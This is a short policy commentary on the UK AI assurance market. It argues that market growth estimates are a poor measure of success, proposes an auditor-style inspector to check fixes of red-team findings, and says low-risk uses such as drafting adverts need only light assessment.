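Growth in the assurance industry isn't a good measure of success. DSIT estimated in November 2024 that the British market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later, the UK government put the potential at over £18.8 billion if barriers to AI adoption came down. Neither figure measures how many customers assurance would protect from bad advice or a leaked bank balance.

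Financial auditing has had the same problem. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditors had approved misleading accounts. Lawmakers kept the requirement for audits and created a body to inspect auditors. A similar inspector for AI could check whether developers fixed the problems a red team found, because fixes would be harder to fake than a report.

Some of the gap should also remain. Participants in CDEI's research wanted less formal methods for low-risk uses and a combination of techniques for high-risk ones. DSIT found that 77% of British businesses using or planning to use AI wanted it for creative work and content, and 70% for administration. Many of those uses, such as drafting a property advertisement that a person will read before publishing, need only a quick risk assessment and a careful reader, and don't justify the cost of a red team.
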